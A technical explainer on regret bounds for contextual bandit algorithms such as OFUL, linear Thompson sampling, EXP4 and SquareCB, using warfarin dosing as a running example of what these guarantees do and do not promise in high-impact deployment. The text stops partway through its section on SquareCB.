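# Regret Bounds for Contextual Bandits and What They Guarantee in High-Impact Deployment

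## The contextual bandit problem and what regret measures

A contextual bandit is a machine-learning system that makes a long series of separate decisions. For each case it observes some information, called the context, picks one of a few available actions and learns how that action turned out, but never how the others would have. The context lets the system treat different cases differently. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because in the original problem a gambler must keep deciding which of several machines with unknown payoffs to play. Websites now use bandit algorithms to pick articles and advertisements, but the first motivation was medical. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in their survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that Thompson took up the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind,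 where a doctor must choose which of several treatments for a disease to give the next patient.

Theorists judge these systems by regret, the reward a system loses over all its decisions compared with a specified better way of making them. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on that loss.

### One round, and what the system does not see

Take a hospital system that starts patients on a blood thinner. It can choose a low, medium or high dose, or no dose. Each decision is one round, and a round has three steps, which Dudik, Hsu and colleagues (2011) set out in *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits*:

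1. The system observes the context x: the patient's age, weight, other medicines, perhaps some genetic markers.
2. It chooses an action a from K possible actions. With three doses and "no dose", K is 4.
3. It observes the reward r of that action alone, say 1 if the patient's clotting stays in the safe range and 0 if it does not.

The process repeats with each new patient up to the horizon T, the total number of decisions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every context. Any one dose may suit some patients and harm others, so the system has to learn a good policy while treating real people.

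The missing outcomes in step 3 cause most of the difficulty. Suppose, ignoring the other two actions, that in one group of patients the low dose works 70% of the time and the medium dose 60%. A simple system tries each dose once and then always gives the one with the better average. With probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the low dose fails on its first patient and the medium dose succeeds. The medium dose's average will then always be above zero, so the system never tries the low dose again and the low dose's average stays at zero. Every later patient gets the worse dose, which lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1 per patient. This possibility adds 0.018 × T to the system's expected loss, or about 180 successes over 10,000 patients.

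*Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) gives the general version. Always choosing the action that looks best so far keeps total regret below a constant, however large T becomes, if the system sees the rewards of all actions after each round. The same rule's regret grows in proportion to T if the system sees only the reward of the action it took. A bandit algorithm therefore has to balance exploiting what it already knows against exploring, which means sometimes giving a dose that does not look best in order to learn more about it.

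Supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because every training case comes with the full answer. Full reinforcement learning adds another: actions change later situations, so the system must also work out which past actions caused a good or bad result. Dudik and colleagues place contextual bandits halfway between the two. Choosing a starting dose for each new patient fits the bandit description reasonably well, because one patient's dose does not affect the next patient's health, but adjusting the same patient's dose every week does not fit, because each dose changes the patient's blood the following week.

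In *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, Bastani and Bayati tested bandit algorithms on a real version of the example, using the records of 5,528 patients taking warfarin. The right dose of this common blood thinner varies up to tenfold between people. A starting dose that is too low risks a stroke, and one that is too high risks internal bleeding. The right dose was under 3 mg a day for 33% of the patients, between 3 and 7 mg for 54%, and above 7 mg for 13%. Bastani and Bayati acknowledge that warfarin dosing is not truly a bandit problem, because physicians adjust the dose over some weeks and end up knowing the right one. They hid the right doses from the algorithms and used them only for scoring. Chemotherapy would be a purer case because nobody learns what a different treatment would have done for the patient, but for the same reason nobody could score an algorithm's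 choices from past records in this way.

### Regret and its comparator

Write μ(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x, and let π be the policy that serves as the comparator. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σ [ μ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Each term is the expected reward the comparator would have had with patient t, minus the expected reward of the action the system took. Losses during learning count in full. This distinguishes regret from best-action identification, an objective that *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats separately and that aims only to find the best action.

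The choice of π matters a great deal. The table gives invented chances of success for five patients, together with the system's choices.

| Patient | No dose | Low | Medium | High | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | medium, 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | medium, 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | high, 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | high, 0.9 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | low, 0.6 |
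| Total | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The best single choice for everyone is the medium dose, with 2.9 expected successes. Against that comparator, the system's regret is 2.9 − 3.3 = −0.4, so it did better than giving everyone the medium dose. Making the best choice for each patient separately would give 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 4.1 expected successes, and against that comparator the same decisions have a regret of 4.1 − 3.3 = 0.8.

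The same thing happens with the warfarin patients. Physicians start everyone on 5 mg a day, a medium dose. Bastani and Bayati set the reward at 0 for the right dose and −1 for a wrong one, so that regret counts wrong doses. The physicians' rule then has zero regret against the best single dose, since it is the best single dose. Against a policy that gives each patient the dose that later proved right, its regret is 46 per 100 patients, or roughly 2,540 over the whole dataset. (This reward also treats an overdose and an underdose as equally bad. Bastani and Bayati point out that one can change that by changing the reward, but regret has no view of harm beyond the reward it starts from.)

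If the comparator is too demanding, no system can keep up with it. Dani and Hayes (2006), in *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*, call the task hopeless unless one restricts the decision sequences that serve as the standard. Suppose two doses each work half the time, independently of each other and of the patient's features. Someone who knew every outcome in advance could pick a working dose for three patients in four on average. No real method can expect to do better than one in two, so it loses an average of a quarter of a success per patient. Textbooks such as Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) therefore define regret against the best rule in a restricted set. In contextual problems that set is usually a class of policies, and a small regret means only that the system came close to the best policy in the class, which may itself be poor.

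### Four quantities under one name

The formula above uses expected rewards, but papers also use several closely related definitions. Realised regret is the total reward that the best policy in hindsight would have earned on these same patients, minus the total the system actually collected. In the earlier example, two doses each work half the time. Suppose the comparator is the best single dose. Over 10,000 patients, whichever dose happened to do better would have succeeded about 5,028 times on average, while any system averages 5,000 successes. The system's realised regret is therefore about 28 on average, although neither dose is better and the system has made no mistake.

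Pseudo-regret removes this effect by choosing the comparator by its expected reward. In the example, pseudo-regret is zero. Expected realised regret is E[max(…)], and pseudo-regret is max E[…], which is never larger. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that random fluctuation alone generally keeps expected realised regret at the order of √T, whereas pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

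The names for these quantities can be confusing. For example, *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) uses "expected regret" for a quantity that coincides with pseudo-regret when the rewards are independent draws from fixed distributions. From here on, "regret" means R(T) with a comparator chosen for its expected reward, and "expected regret" means the average of R(T) over the randomness of patients, outcomes and the algorithm's choices.

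Expected regret is an average over hypothetical repetitions, so it may not reassure a hospital that will run the system once. An expected regret of 200 over 10,000 patients is compatible with a 2% chance of a regret of 10,000 and a 98% chance of no regret. For this reason, researchers are also interested in high-probability bounds, which guarantee that regret stays below some figure with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. The two kinds of guarantee can differ for the same algorithm. UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard algorithm, adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest sum. Its expected regret grows only logarithmically with the horizon T. But Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that when the algorithm does not know T beforehand, the probability of a regret proportional to T shrinks no faster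 than a power of T.

In ordinary use, a hospital cannot calculate any of these quantities from its records, because that requires μ, which is unknown. For this reason, *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (2021) reports the share of wrong doses on the warfarin data instead. That share can be calculated only because physicians later found the right doses.

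### What "sublinear" means in patients

Most results in the field show that regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T. For example, an algorithm might have a regret bound of 2√T, measured in successful treatments.

| Patients (T) | Bound on total regret | Per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

Under a sublinear bound, the average loss per patient tends to zero, but the permitted total keeps rising. Sublinearity also describes what happens at large T, and a hospital may not have that many patients. The simple system described earlier, which could lock onto the worse dose forever, lost 0.018 per patient because of its unlucky start. Over 10,000 patients that comes to 180, less than the 200 that the sublinear bound allows. The two totals are equal at about 12,300 patients, and the difference is dramatic only at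 a million, where the simple system loses 18,000 and the bound allows 2,000.

Constants also matter, and 2 is optimistically small. Dudik and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of one of their algorithms against the best of N policies is at most 16 √(2TK ln(4T²N/δ)). With 4 actions, 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 patients, this bound is about 24,700. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 10,000 anyway, and the bound adds no information until there are around 69,000 patients. The algorithm may well do far better in practice, but the evidence for that comes from experiments, not the bound.

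Experiments on the warfarin data show how poorly a bandit algorithm can perform in its early rounds. Bastani and Bayati's algorithm needed about 200 patients before it beat the physicians' fixed medium dose. The three existing algorithms they compared it with were all still behind the physicians after 1,500 patients, and two were still behind at the end of the data.

### Upper and lower, worst case and gap

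An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret stays below a given level on every problem that satisfies the assumptions. A lower bound limits how small a regret guarantee any algorithm can have. When the two bounds grow at the same rate, a better algorithm can improve the guarantee only by a constant factor.

Bounds also differ in what they assume. A worst-case bound holds for every problem of a given size. Without contexts, the best possible worst-case guarantee with K actions is of order √(KT). A gap-dependent bound uses the differences between the expected reward of the best action and those of the others, and is often smaller. For the doses that work 70% and 60% of the time, the gap is 0.1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound for UCB, with its tuning parameter set to 3, is then 60 ln T + 3, or about 556 at 10,000 patients. Their lower bound, which applies in the limit of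 large T, is roughly 4.4 ln T, or 41 at the same number of patients. Both grow logarithmically, but the upper bound is more than ten times the lower one.

If the gap shrinks to 0.01, the same upper bound rises to about 5,500, although giving everyone the worse dose would produce a regret of only 100. Small gaps are hard to detect, but each wrong choice also adds little regret, and a gap-dependent bound reflects only the difficulty of detection. The worst case is an intermediate gap, large enough for wrong choices to matter but small enough to go undetected for most of the T rounds.

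Bastani and Bayati note that the usual gap-dependent bounds do not carry over to contextual bandits, because the gap varies between patients and is almost zero for those on the border between needing a low and a medium dose. They assume instead that such patients are rare, so that the chance of falling within a distance κ of a border is at most a constant times κ. Under this and other assumptions, including that rewards are linear in the patient's features and that patients are drawn independently from one population, regret grows at most as the square of log T. Whether a given hospital's patients satisfy these conditions is an empirical question.

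A hospital considering such a system will want to know how many patients would fare worse than under present practice, whether anyone could receive a dose that the rules forbid, how bad a single decision could be, and whether the system's makers would still stand by their answer if the patients changed. A regret bound is a limit on one total, relative to one comparator, under stated assumptions. Anyone who wants to base a safety case on it needs to know which of these questions, if any, the bound can be used to answer.

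## How a regret bound is proved for linear rewards

A hospital can use a regret bound to answer some questions but not others, depending on what goes into the bound's proof. OFUL (from "optimism in the face of uncertainty" and "linear") is a good example. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, introduced and analysed the algorithm, and later papers on linear bandits reuse many of its parts.

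OFUL assumes that expected rewards are linear. Suppose a hospital describes each patient by 39 numbers, such as age, weight and markers for other medicines, and the chance of success with a given dose is a weighted sum of these numbers. Each dose has its own 39 weights, which nobody knows in advance. Leaving out "no dose" to keep the example small, three doses give 117 unknown weights. Let θ be the list of all these weights and d = 117 its dimension. For patient x and dose a, let φ(x, a) be a list of 117 numbers, with the patient's features in the places that belong to dose a and zeros everywhere else. The model is then

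μ(x, a) = φ(x, a) · θ,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The system never sees μ. It sees a success or a failure, which is μ plus some noise. The proof puts no condition on how patients arrive, so they need not come from one stable population, but the same θ has to apply to all of them.

### Estimating the weights

After t patients, OFUL estimates θ by regularised least squares. It looks for weights that keep the squared differences between predicted and observed rewards small, and it adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

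θ̂(t) = V(t)⁻¹ Σ φₛrₛ, with V(t) = λI + Σ φₛφₛᵀ.

Both sums run over the patients s = 1, …, t. Here φₛ is the feature list of patient s combined with the dose the patient received, rₛ is the reward, and I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, the estimate would not be unique until the system had seen at least 117 sufficiently different cases. The penalty biases the estimate towards zero, and the proof has to account for this.

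The matrix V(t) acts as a count of the evidence. If every patient had one feature, equal to 1, and received the same dose, V(t) would simply be the number λ + t. With 117 weights, it keeps such a count for every combination of features and dose. For a new patient and a possible dose with feature list φ, the quantity

w = √(φᵀ V(t)⁻¹ φ)

measures how poorly the data cover that combination. In the one-feature case, w is 1/√(λ + t), the usual rate at which an average becomes more precise. A patient who resembles many earlier recipients of the high dose has a small w for the high dose, but may have a large w for the low one.

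### A confidence ellipsoid from data the system chose itself

OFUL also needs a bound on the distance between θ̂(t) and θ. Textbook confidence intervals assume that earlier results did not influence which data came next, but a bandit algorithm uses those results to choose each dose.

A dose's recorded average can be biased when earlier outcomes determine whether the dose is given again. Suppose the low dose works for 70% of patients, and the system gives it to a second patient only if it worked for the first. With probability 0.3, the first patient's treatment fails and the recorded average stays at 0. Otherwise, the expected average over the two patients is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. The expected recorded average is therefore 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, below the true rate of 0.7, even though the dose had a 70% chance of working each time it was given. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name three earlier papers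 that made errors because they overlooked how later choices depend on earlier outcomes.

The proof relies on a property that is weaker than independence and still holds when the system uses earlier outcomes to choose doses. Given everything that happened before and the dose chosen, the noise in the next patient's outcome averages zero. Mathematicians call a running total of such terms a martingale. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are the classic example, because no rule for choosing the stakes can produce an expected gain.

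Write ηₛ for the noise in patient s's outcome and Z(t) = Σ ηₛφₛ for the accumulated noise. The proof assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant σ, meaning that the average of exp(cη) is at most exp(c²σ²/2) for every number c. Loosely, large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Rewards of 0 or 1 satisfy this with σ = 1/2. To shorten the formulas, take σ = 1 for a moment and let D(t) = det V(t) / det(λI), which measures how much the evidence has grown since the start. The central object of the proof is

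M(t) = exp(½ Z(t)ᵀV(t)⁻¹Z(t)) / √D(t).

M(t) starts at 1, is never negative, and its expected next value is never more than its current value. For any fixed list of numbers u, exp(u·Z(t) − ½ Σ (u·φₛ)²) has these properties, because each new patient multiplies it by a positive factor whose expected value is at most 1, which is the sub-Gaussian condition. M(t) is the average of this expression over all u, with weights from a normal distribution, so it has the same properties.

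Such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. In general, the chance that M(t) ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all t at once,

Z(t)ᵀV(t)⁻¹Z(t) ≤ log D(t) + 2 log(1/δ).

The estimation error θ̂(t) − θ consists of this accumulated noise and the bias from the penalty. Putting σ back in and adding an allowance for the bias gives Theorem 2 of the paper: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies, at every t, among the lists u that satisfy

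√((u − θ̂(t))ᵀ V(t) (u − θ̂(t))) ≤ ρ(t), where ρ(t) = σ√(log D(t) + 2 log(1/δ)) + √λ S.

S is an upper limit on the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the user has to supply it. This confidence set is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate, narrow in directions where the system has plenty of data and long where it has little. For every patient and every dose, the predicted expected reward φ · θ̂(t) then differs from the true one by at most ρ(t) × w, which is called the confidence width.

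Because the statement covers all t together, a hospital can inspect the estimates after any patient without weakening the guarantee.

### Choosing optimistically

For each dose, OFUL calculates the highest expected reward under any list of weights in the ellipsoid, which equals the predicted reward plus the confidence width. It then gives the dose with the highest optimistic value. This is the UCB rule applied to a linear model.

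Suppose the system predicts a 60% chance of success for the medium dose, give or take 5 points, and 50% for the high dose, give or take 20. The optimistic values are 65% and 70%, so the system chooses the high dose. If the intervals are correct, the medium dose works at most 65% of the time and the high dose at least 30%. The regret from this choice is therefore at most 35 points, which is less than twice the high dose's width of 20 points.

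The same reasoning works in general. Let ℓₜ be the regret in round t, meaning the expected reward of the best dose for patient t minus that of the dose given. The best dose's true value is no higher than its own optimistic value, which is no higher than the optimistic value of the dose that OFUL chose. The chosen dose's optimistic value lies one width above its prediction, and its prediction lies at most one width above its true value. So

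ℓₜ ≤ 2 ρ(t−1) wₜ,

where wₜ belongs to the dose that patient t actually received.

Optimism is useful because it removes the uncertainty about the best dose from the bound. If OFUL makes a large mistake, its estimate for the dose it gave must have been very uncertain, and giving the dose reduces that uncertainty. A greedy system, which always gives the dose with the best prediction, lacks this protection, which is why the simple system that tried each dose once could keep giving the worse one. The drawback of optimism is that OFUL tends to choose doses with little evidence behind them, and regret counts the outcomes of the patients who receive them only as part of a total.

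### Adding up the rounds

To limit total regret, the proof has to show that the wₜ cannot stay large forever. Adding one patient to V changes its determinant in a simple way:

det V(t) = det V(t−1) × (1 + wₜ²).

Multiplying over all patients gives D(T) = Π (1 + wₜ²), so every poorly covered case makes D grow, but its growth is limited. If every feature list has a squared length of at most L, the diagonal entries of V(T) add up to at most λd + TL. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when the evidence is spread evenly over all d directions, which gives log D(T) ≤ d log(1 + TL/(λd)).

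For any number y between 0 and 1, y ≤ 2 log(1 + y). Therefore

Σ min(1, wₜ²) ≤ 2 log D(T) ≤ 2d log(1 + TL/(λd)).

With 117 weights, 20,000 patients and λ = L = 1, the right-hand side is about 1,204. If every patient were as poorly covered as the first, the sum would be 20,000.

The last step turns a limit on squares into a limit on the sum. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, Σ ℓₜ ≤ √(T Σ ℓₜ²), which is where the square root of T comes from. The two sides are equal only if the system loses the same amount on every patient. Since one round's regret is at most 2 when expected rewards lie between −1 and 1, and ρ is at least 1 in the cases of interest, ℓₜ is at most 2ρ(T) min(1, wₜ). Putting the pieces together,

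R(T) ≤ ρ(T) √(8T log D(T)).

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues state the result in a slightly looser form as Theorem 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every T,

R(T) ≤ 4 √(Td log(λ + TL/d)) × ( √λ S + σ √(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + TL/(λd))) ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of patients | 20,000 |
| d | number of unknown weights | 117 |
| δ | permitted probability that the bound fails | 0.05 |
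| λ | size of the penalty, at least 1 | 1 |
| σ | noise constant (the paper writes R) | 1/2 |
| S | upper limit on the length of θ | 1 |
| L | upper limit on the squared length of any feature list | 1 |

L has the same meaning as in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), an earlier version of the work by the same three researchers. When L = 1, limiting the length is equivalent to limiting its square.

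Ignoring logarithms, the bound is of order d√T. One factor of √d comes from the radius ρ, and the other from the number of directions in which the system has to collect evidence. The comparator here is as demanding as it can be without foreseeing the noise: the best dose for each individual patient. OFUL can compete with it only because the proof assumes that a linear rule describes the expected rewards exactly. (With unlimited actions, no algorithm can improve on the order d√T by more than logarithmic factors. With a few actions, a more complicated algorithm achieves an order of √(dT).)

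The paper also proves a gap-dependent bound. If the best dose beats the second best by at least Δ for every patient, then ℓₜ is either zero or at least Δ, so ℓₜ ≤ ℓₜ²/Δ. Using this inequality instead of the Cauchy-Schwarz step gives a regret bound that grows only like a power of log T. But Δ is tiny if the two best doses are nearly equal for even one patient. Even with Δ = 0.1, the bound is more than eight million after 20,000 patients.

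### From high probability to expectation

Theorem 3 leaves open what happens in the remaining 5% of cases, when the true θ falls outside the ellipsoid at some point. The system may then keep giving a wrong dose without detecting the error. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst it can do is lose T. Let B(δ) be the right-hand side of Theorem 3. Then

expected regret ≤ B(δ) + δT.

With δ fixed at 0.05, the second term is 1,000 for 20,000 patients, and it grows in proportion to T. If the hospital instead runs OFUL with δ = 1/T, the second term is 1. The first term barely changes, because δ enters it only through a logarithm. In the dosing example, lowering δ from 1/20 to 1/20,000 raises B by about 1%.

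The choice of δ also reconciles two results for bandits without contexts. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues present a version of UCB whose regret, with probability 1 − δ, stays below a constant however many rounds follow. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that expected regret must grow at least like log T. These results are compatible because a fixed δ allows a small chance of regret proportional to T, which counts toward expected regret. Setting δ = 1/T keeps that contribution bounded, but the constant then becomes a multiple of log T. A hospital given such a bound should therefore ask how likely regret is to exceed it, and what can happen when it does.

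### Thompson sampling and the extra root of d

Many practitioners prefer Thompson sampling, a method from Thompson's 1933 paper that explores by randomizing its choices. Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved the first regret bounds of this kind for its contextual form in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*. The algorithm computes the same θ̂ and V as OFUL, with λ = 1. For each new patient, it draws a list of weights from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance v²V⁻¹, then gives the dose that would be best if those weights were the true ones. When a dose has little evidence behind it, its predicted reward varies widely between draws, so the algorithm sometimes chooses it.

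Thompson sampling can be easier to compute than OFUL, which has to search over doses and parameter lists together. That search can be NP-hard when the possible actions form a continuous set, whereas Thompson sampling only has to find the best action for one drawn list. With three doses, both calculations are trivial.

Agrawal and Goyal's bound holds with probability 1 − δ and is of order d^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithms, which is a factor of √d larger than OFUL's. The extra factor comes from the scale v of the random draws. The proof requires that, in every round, the drawn weights have a reasonable chance of making the best dose look at least as good as it is. The estimate for the best dose can be too low by up to ρw, and ρ grows like √d. A draw with the ordinary spread of a Bayesian posterior (the distribution that describes what is plausible given the data) typically moves the prediction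 for any one dose by only about σw, so it would almost never make up a shortfall of ρw.

Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, explain this geometrically. The random draw is about as long as the estimation error but points in a random direction. If the best action lines up with the error, only about 1/√d of the draw's length helps. OFUL doesn't have this problem because it searches the ellipsoid in every direction.

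Agrawal and Goyal therefore widen the draws and set v = σ√(9d ln(T/δ)). Wider draws also lead to more overestimation of bad actions. If there are very many actions, some will point in nearly the same direction as the draw's deviation from the estimate, so the full length of that deviation affects their predicted rewards. This adds the extra √d to the bound. With only K actions, the proof has to control the error in only K predictions, and the extra factor is about √(log K) instead. Agrawal and Goyal's bound uses whichever factor is smaller. For a hospital choosing among three doses, the extra factor is small, but the bound still requires the wider draws.

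Those draws are very wide. In the dosing example, v is about 58, more than 100 times its value for an ordinary posterior. Even after 20,000 patients, spread evenly over all directions, the drawn chances of success would have a standard deviation of about 4.4. Real chances lie between 0 and 1, so the algorithm would still be picking doses almost at random.

Hamidi and Bayati show that leaving out the widening isn't safe in general. In one of their examples, some early rounds introduce small errors into the estimate in many directions. Every later round then offers a choice between a good action that combines all of these directions and an action whose features are all zero. The small errors add up to an underestimate of the good action's reward, so the algorithm almost always picks the other one. It learns nothing from that choice, so it keeps incurring regret for a number of rounds that is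 exponential in d. Similarly, a dosing system that keeps choosing "no dose" would learn nothing about the doses. A mismatch between the assumed and actual noise or prior is enough to cause this failure, even if the actual noise is smaller than assumed.

*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) shows that the widening amounts to raising the likelihood of the data to a power α below 1, so that each observation counts for less. With α = 1/117, 117 patients count as much as one patient would without the widening. The paper proves a bound of order d^(3/2)√T on expected regret directly, without δ as an input, and a lower bound of the same order in d and T for α proportional to 1/d. When actions are unlimited, the extra √d therefore comes from the widened algorithm itself, and a better proof could not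 remove it.

A more favourable bound holds when θ is drawn from the algorithm's prior. Regret averaged over such draws is of order d√T without any widening. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) sharpens this result and shows that a vague prior adds a one-off amount of regret from exploration, roughly proportional to d, instead of multiplying the √T term. But this is an average over many hypothetical hospitals, each with its own θ. A real hospital has one θ, and its regret can exceed the bound on the average.

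### What the bound gives for 20,000 patients

With the values in the table, the first factor of Theorem 3 is

4 √(20,000 × 117 × log(1 + 20,000/117)) ≈ 13,900,

and the second is

1 + ½ √(2 log 20 + 117 log(1 + 20,000/117)) ≈ 13.3.

Their product is about 185,000. This is more than nine times the most the system could lose, which is 20,000, so the bound does not exclude any possible outcome.

| Patients | Bound on total regret | Per patient |
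|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 185,000 | 9.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,250,000 | 2.3 |
| 7,500,000 | 7,500,000 | 1.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 33,600,000 | 0.34 |

The bound becomes informative after about 7.5 million patients. Using the tighter constant from the derivation, √8 instead of 4, lowers the bound for 20,000 patients to about 131,000 and makes it informative after about 3.2 million patients. Doubling S adds only about 14,000 to the bound.

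The number of weights matters far more. With 20,000 patients and three doses, Theorem 3 gives a bound below the maximum possible regret of 20,000 only if the hospital uses at most two features per patient. Even if the system ignored patients' features and learned one number per dose, the bound would be about 11,200, more than half of that maximum.

The evidence is spread too thinly to give a useful limit on a single round's regret. Dividing 20,000 patients evenly over 117 directions gives about 171 per direction, so w is 0.076. The limit, 2ρw, is therefore still about 2 when the last patient arrives, even though no patient can lose more than 1.

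OFUL may still perform well, since its actual regret can be lower than the bound. The proof counts a loss of twice the confidence width in every round, even if the system chose the best dose and lost nothing. The bound must also hold for every possible θ and sequence of patients, including sequences that an opponent designed to keep the system uncertain.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues simulated OFUL with two unknown weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, δ = 0.0001 and 10,000 rounds, and repeated the simulation ten times. For these settings, Theorem 3 with λ = 1 gives a regret bound of about 2,630. Their plot covers regrets up to 3,000, and they describe OFUL as an order of magnitude better than an older algorithm on the same plot, so OFUL's measured regret must have been around 300 or less, roughly a tenth of the bound. A variant that updates its optimistic parameters only when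 det V has grown by a set factor performed similarly with about 350 times less computation.

The older algorithm, by Dani, Hayes and Kakade, also chooses optimistically, but it uses a larger ellipsoid. In the dosing example, the ellipsoid's radius after 20,000 patients would be about 920, compared with 13.3 for OFUL. The radius determines how much the algorithm explores, so proving that a smaller ellipsoid is enough improved the algorithm itself.

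The simulation is weak evidence about the dosing example because two weights are much easier to learn than 117. OFUL chooses doses using the radius from the proof. If the data were spread evenly over all 117 directions, the confidence width would still be about 1.0 after 20,000 patients, which is as large as the greatest possible difference in expected reward between two doses. OFUL would still be choosing doses largely by how uncertain their rewards are. Real patients' features tend to be correlated, which concentrates the evidence in fewer directions and narrows the widths there, but only an experiment on realistic data can show by how much.

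Luo and Bayati, in *Geometry-Aware Approaches for Balancing Performance and Theoretical Guarantees in Linear Bandits*, note that greedy selection and Thompson sampling without widened draws usually perform well in experiments, but the greedy rule has no general guarantee, and plain Thompson sampling can fail badly on some problems. To address this, they take the ratio of the uncertainty about the best dose, which optimism removed from the proof, to the uncertainty about the dose given. If the ratio stays small, an OFUL-style argument works for these algorithms too. Nobody knows which dose is best, but the ellipsoid rules some out, so the system can calculate an upper limit on the ratio from its own data and change how it chooses doses when the limit gets too high. The corrected algorithms have a guarantee of order d√T, and in simulations on synthetic and real data they kept most of the original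 algorithms' performance.

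## Bounds for other model classes, and the regret no algorithm can avoid

OFUL's guarantee depends on a linear rule that describes every dose's chance of success exactly. A hospital may instead have a list of candidate dosing policies, or a nonlinear machine-learning model that predicts outcomes well. Regret bounds exist for both situations, and in the dosing example they are much tighter than OFUL's.

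### Competing with a list of policies

Suppose the hospital has N policies, each of which assigns a dose to every patient. EXP4, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire introduced in 2002, competes with the best policy on the list. A simple version starts every policy with a weight of 1 and repeats four steps:

1. For each dose a, the system sets p(a) to the share of the total weight that belongs to policies recommending a for this patient.
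2. It draws a dose from these probabilities and observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 minus the reward.
3. It assigns an estimated loss of ℓ/p(a) to every policy that recommended the chosen dose, and 0 to the others.
4. It multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−η × estimated loss), where η sets the speed of learning.

Dividing by p(a) makes up for the missing outcomes. If a dose has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, the system records its loss a tenth of the time and multiplies it by ten, so the estimate is correct on average.

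The proof tracks the total weight. In each round, its logarithm falls by at least η times the weighted average of the estimated losses, minus η²/2 times the weighted average of their squares. Over all rounds it can fall by at most ln N plus η times the best policy's estimated loss, because the total always includes that policy's own weight. The expected average of the squares is at most K per round, since each dose adds at most p(a)²/p(a)² = 1. Therefore

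expected regret ≤ ln N/η + ηKT/2 = √(2KT ln N), with η = √(2 ln N/(KT)).

For 4 actions, 1,000 policies and 10,000 patients, this bound is about 743. The comparator is whichever of the 1,000 policies does best on these same patients. The proof assumes nothing about how outcomes arise, so the bound holds even if an opponent fixed every outcome in advance. Dudik and colleagues compare their algorithms with the policy that has the highest expected reward in a stable population. Their bound for the same numbers is about 24,700, though it holds with 95% probability rather than only on average.

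Because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, the class of policies can be enormous. If each of the 117 weights in the three-dose linear model can take 100 values between −1 and 1, there are 10²³⁴ policies, yet the bound for 20,000 patients is only about 8,000. Rounding the weights adds at most about 2,500 if the linear model is exact. OFUL's bound for the same problem was 185,000. But EXP4 has to store and update a separate weight for each policy, and no computer can hold 10²³⁴ weights.

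Dudik and colleagues avoid going through the list of policies by calling an optimisation oracle, a program that finds the best policy for a dataset in which every action has a reward. The running time then grows only with a power of log N. Their simplest algorithm isn't practical to compute, but it shows how the exploration works. It discards policies that are clearly worse than the best, and randomises its actions so that it can estimate the value of every remaining policy with limited variance. To keep the estimates stable, it gives every action a minimum probability in every round. With the numbers above and δ = 0.05, each dose goes to at least 340 of the first 10,000 patients on average, however badly it has performed. The version of EXP4 described here only gives doses that at least one policy on the list recommends.

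### Turning predictions into dose probabilities

SquareCB needs only a regression method that predicts the reward of each action and updates after each outcome. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) showed in *Beyond UCB* that a 1999 rule for turning these predictions into probabilities of choosing each action works with any such method, whether it fits a linear model or a neural network.

For one patient, let ŷ(a) be the predicted reward of dose a, b the dose with the highest prediction, and g(a) = ŷ(b) − ŷ(a) the predicted shortfall of dose a. SquareCB gives every dose other than b the probability

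p(a) = 1 / (K + γ g(a)),

and b receives the rest. A larger γ means less exploration. Suppose γ is 20 and the predictions are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Dose | Predicted reward | Shortfall g | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0 | 1 − 1/5 − 1/11 ≈ 0.709 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/(3 + 2) = 0.200 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1/(3 + 8) ≈ 0.091 |

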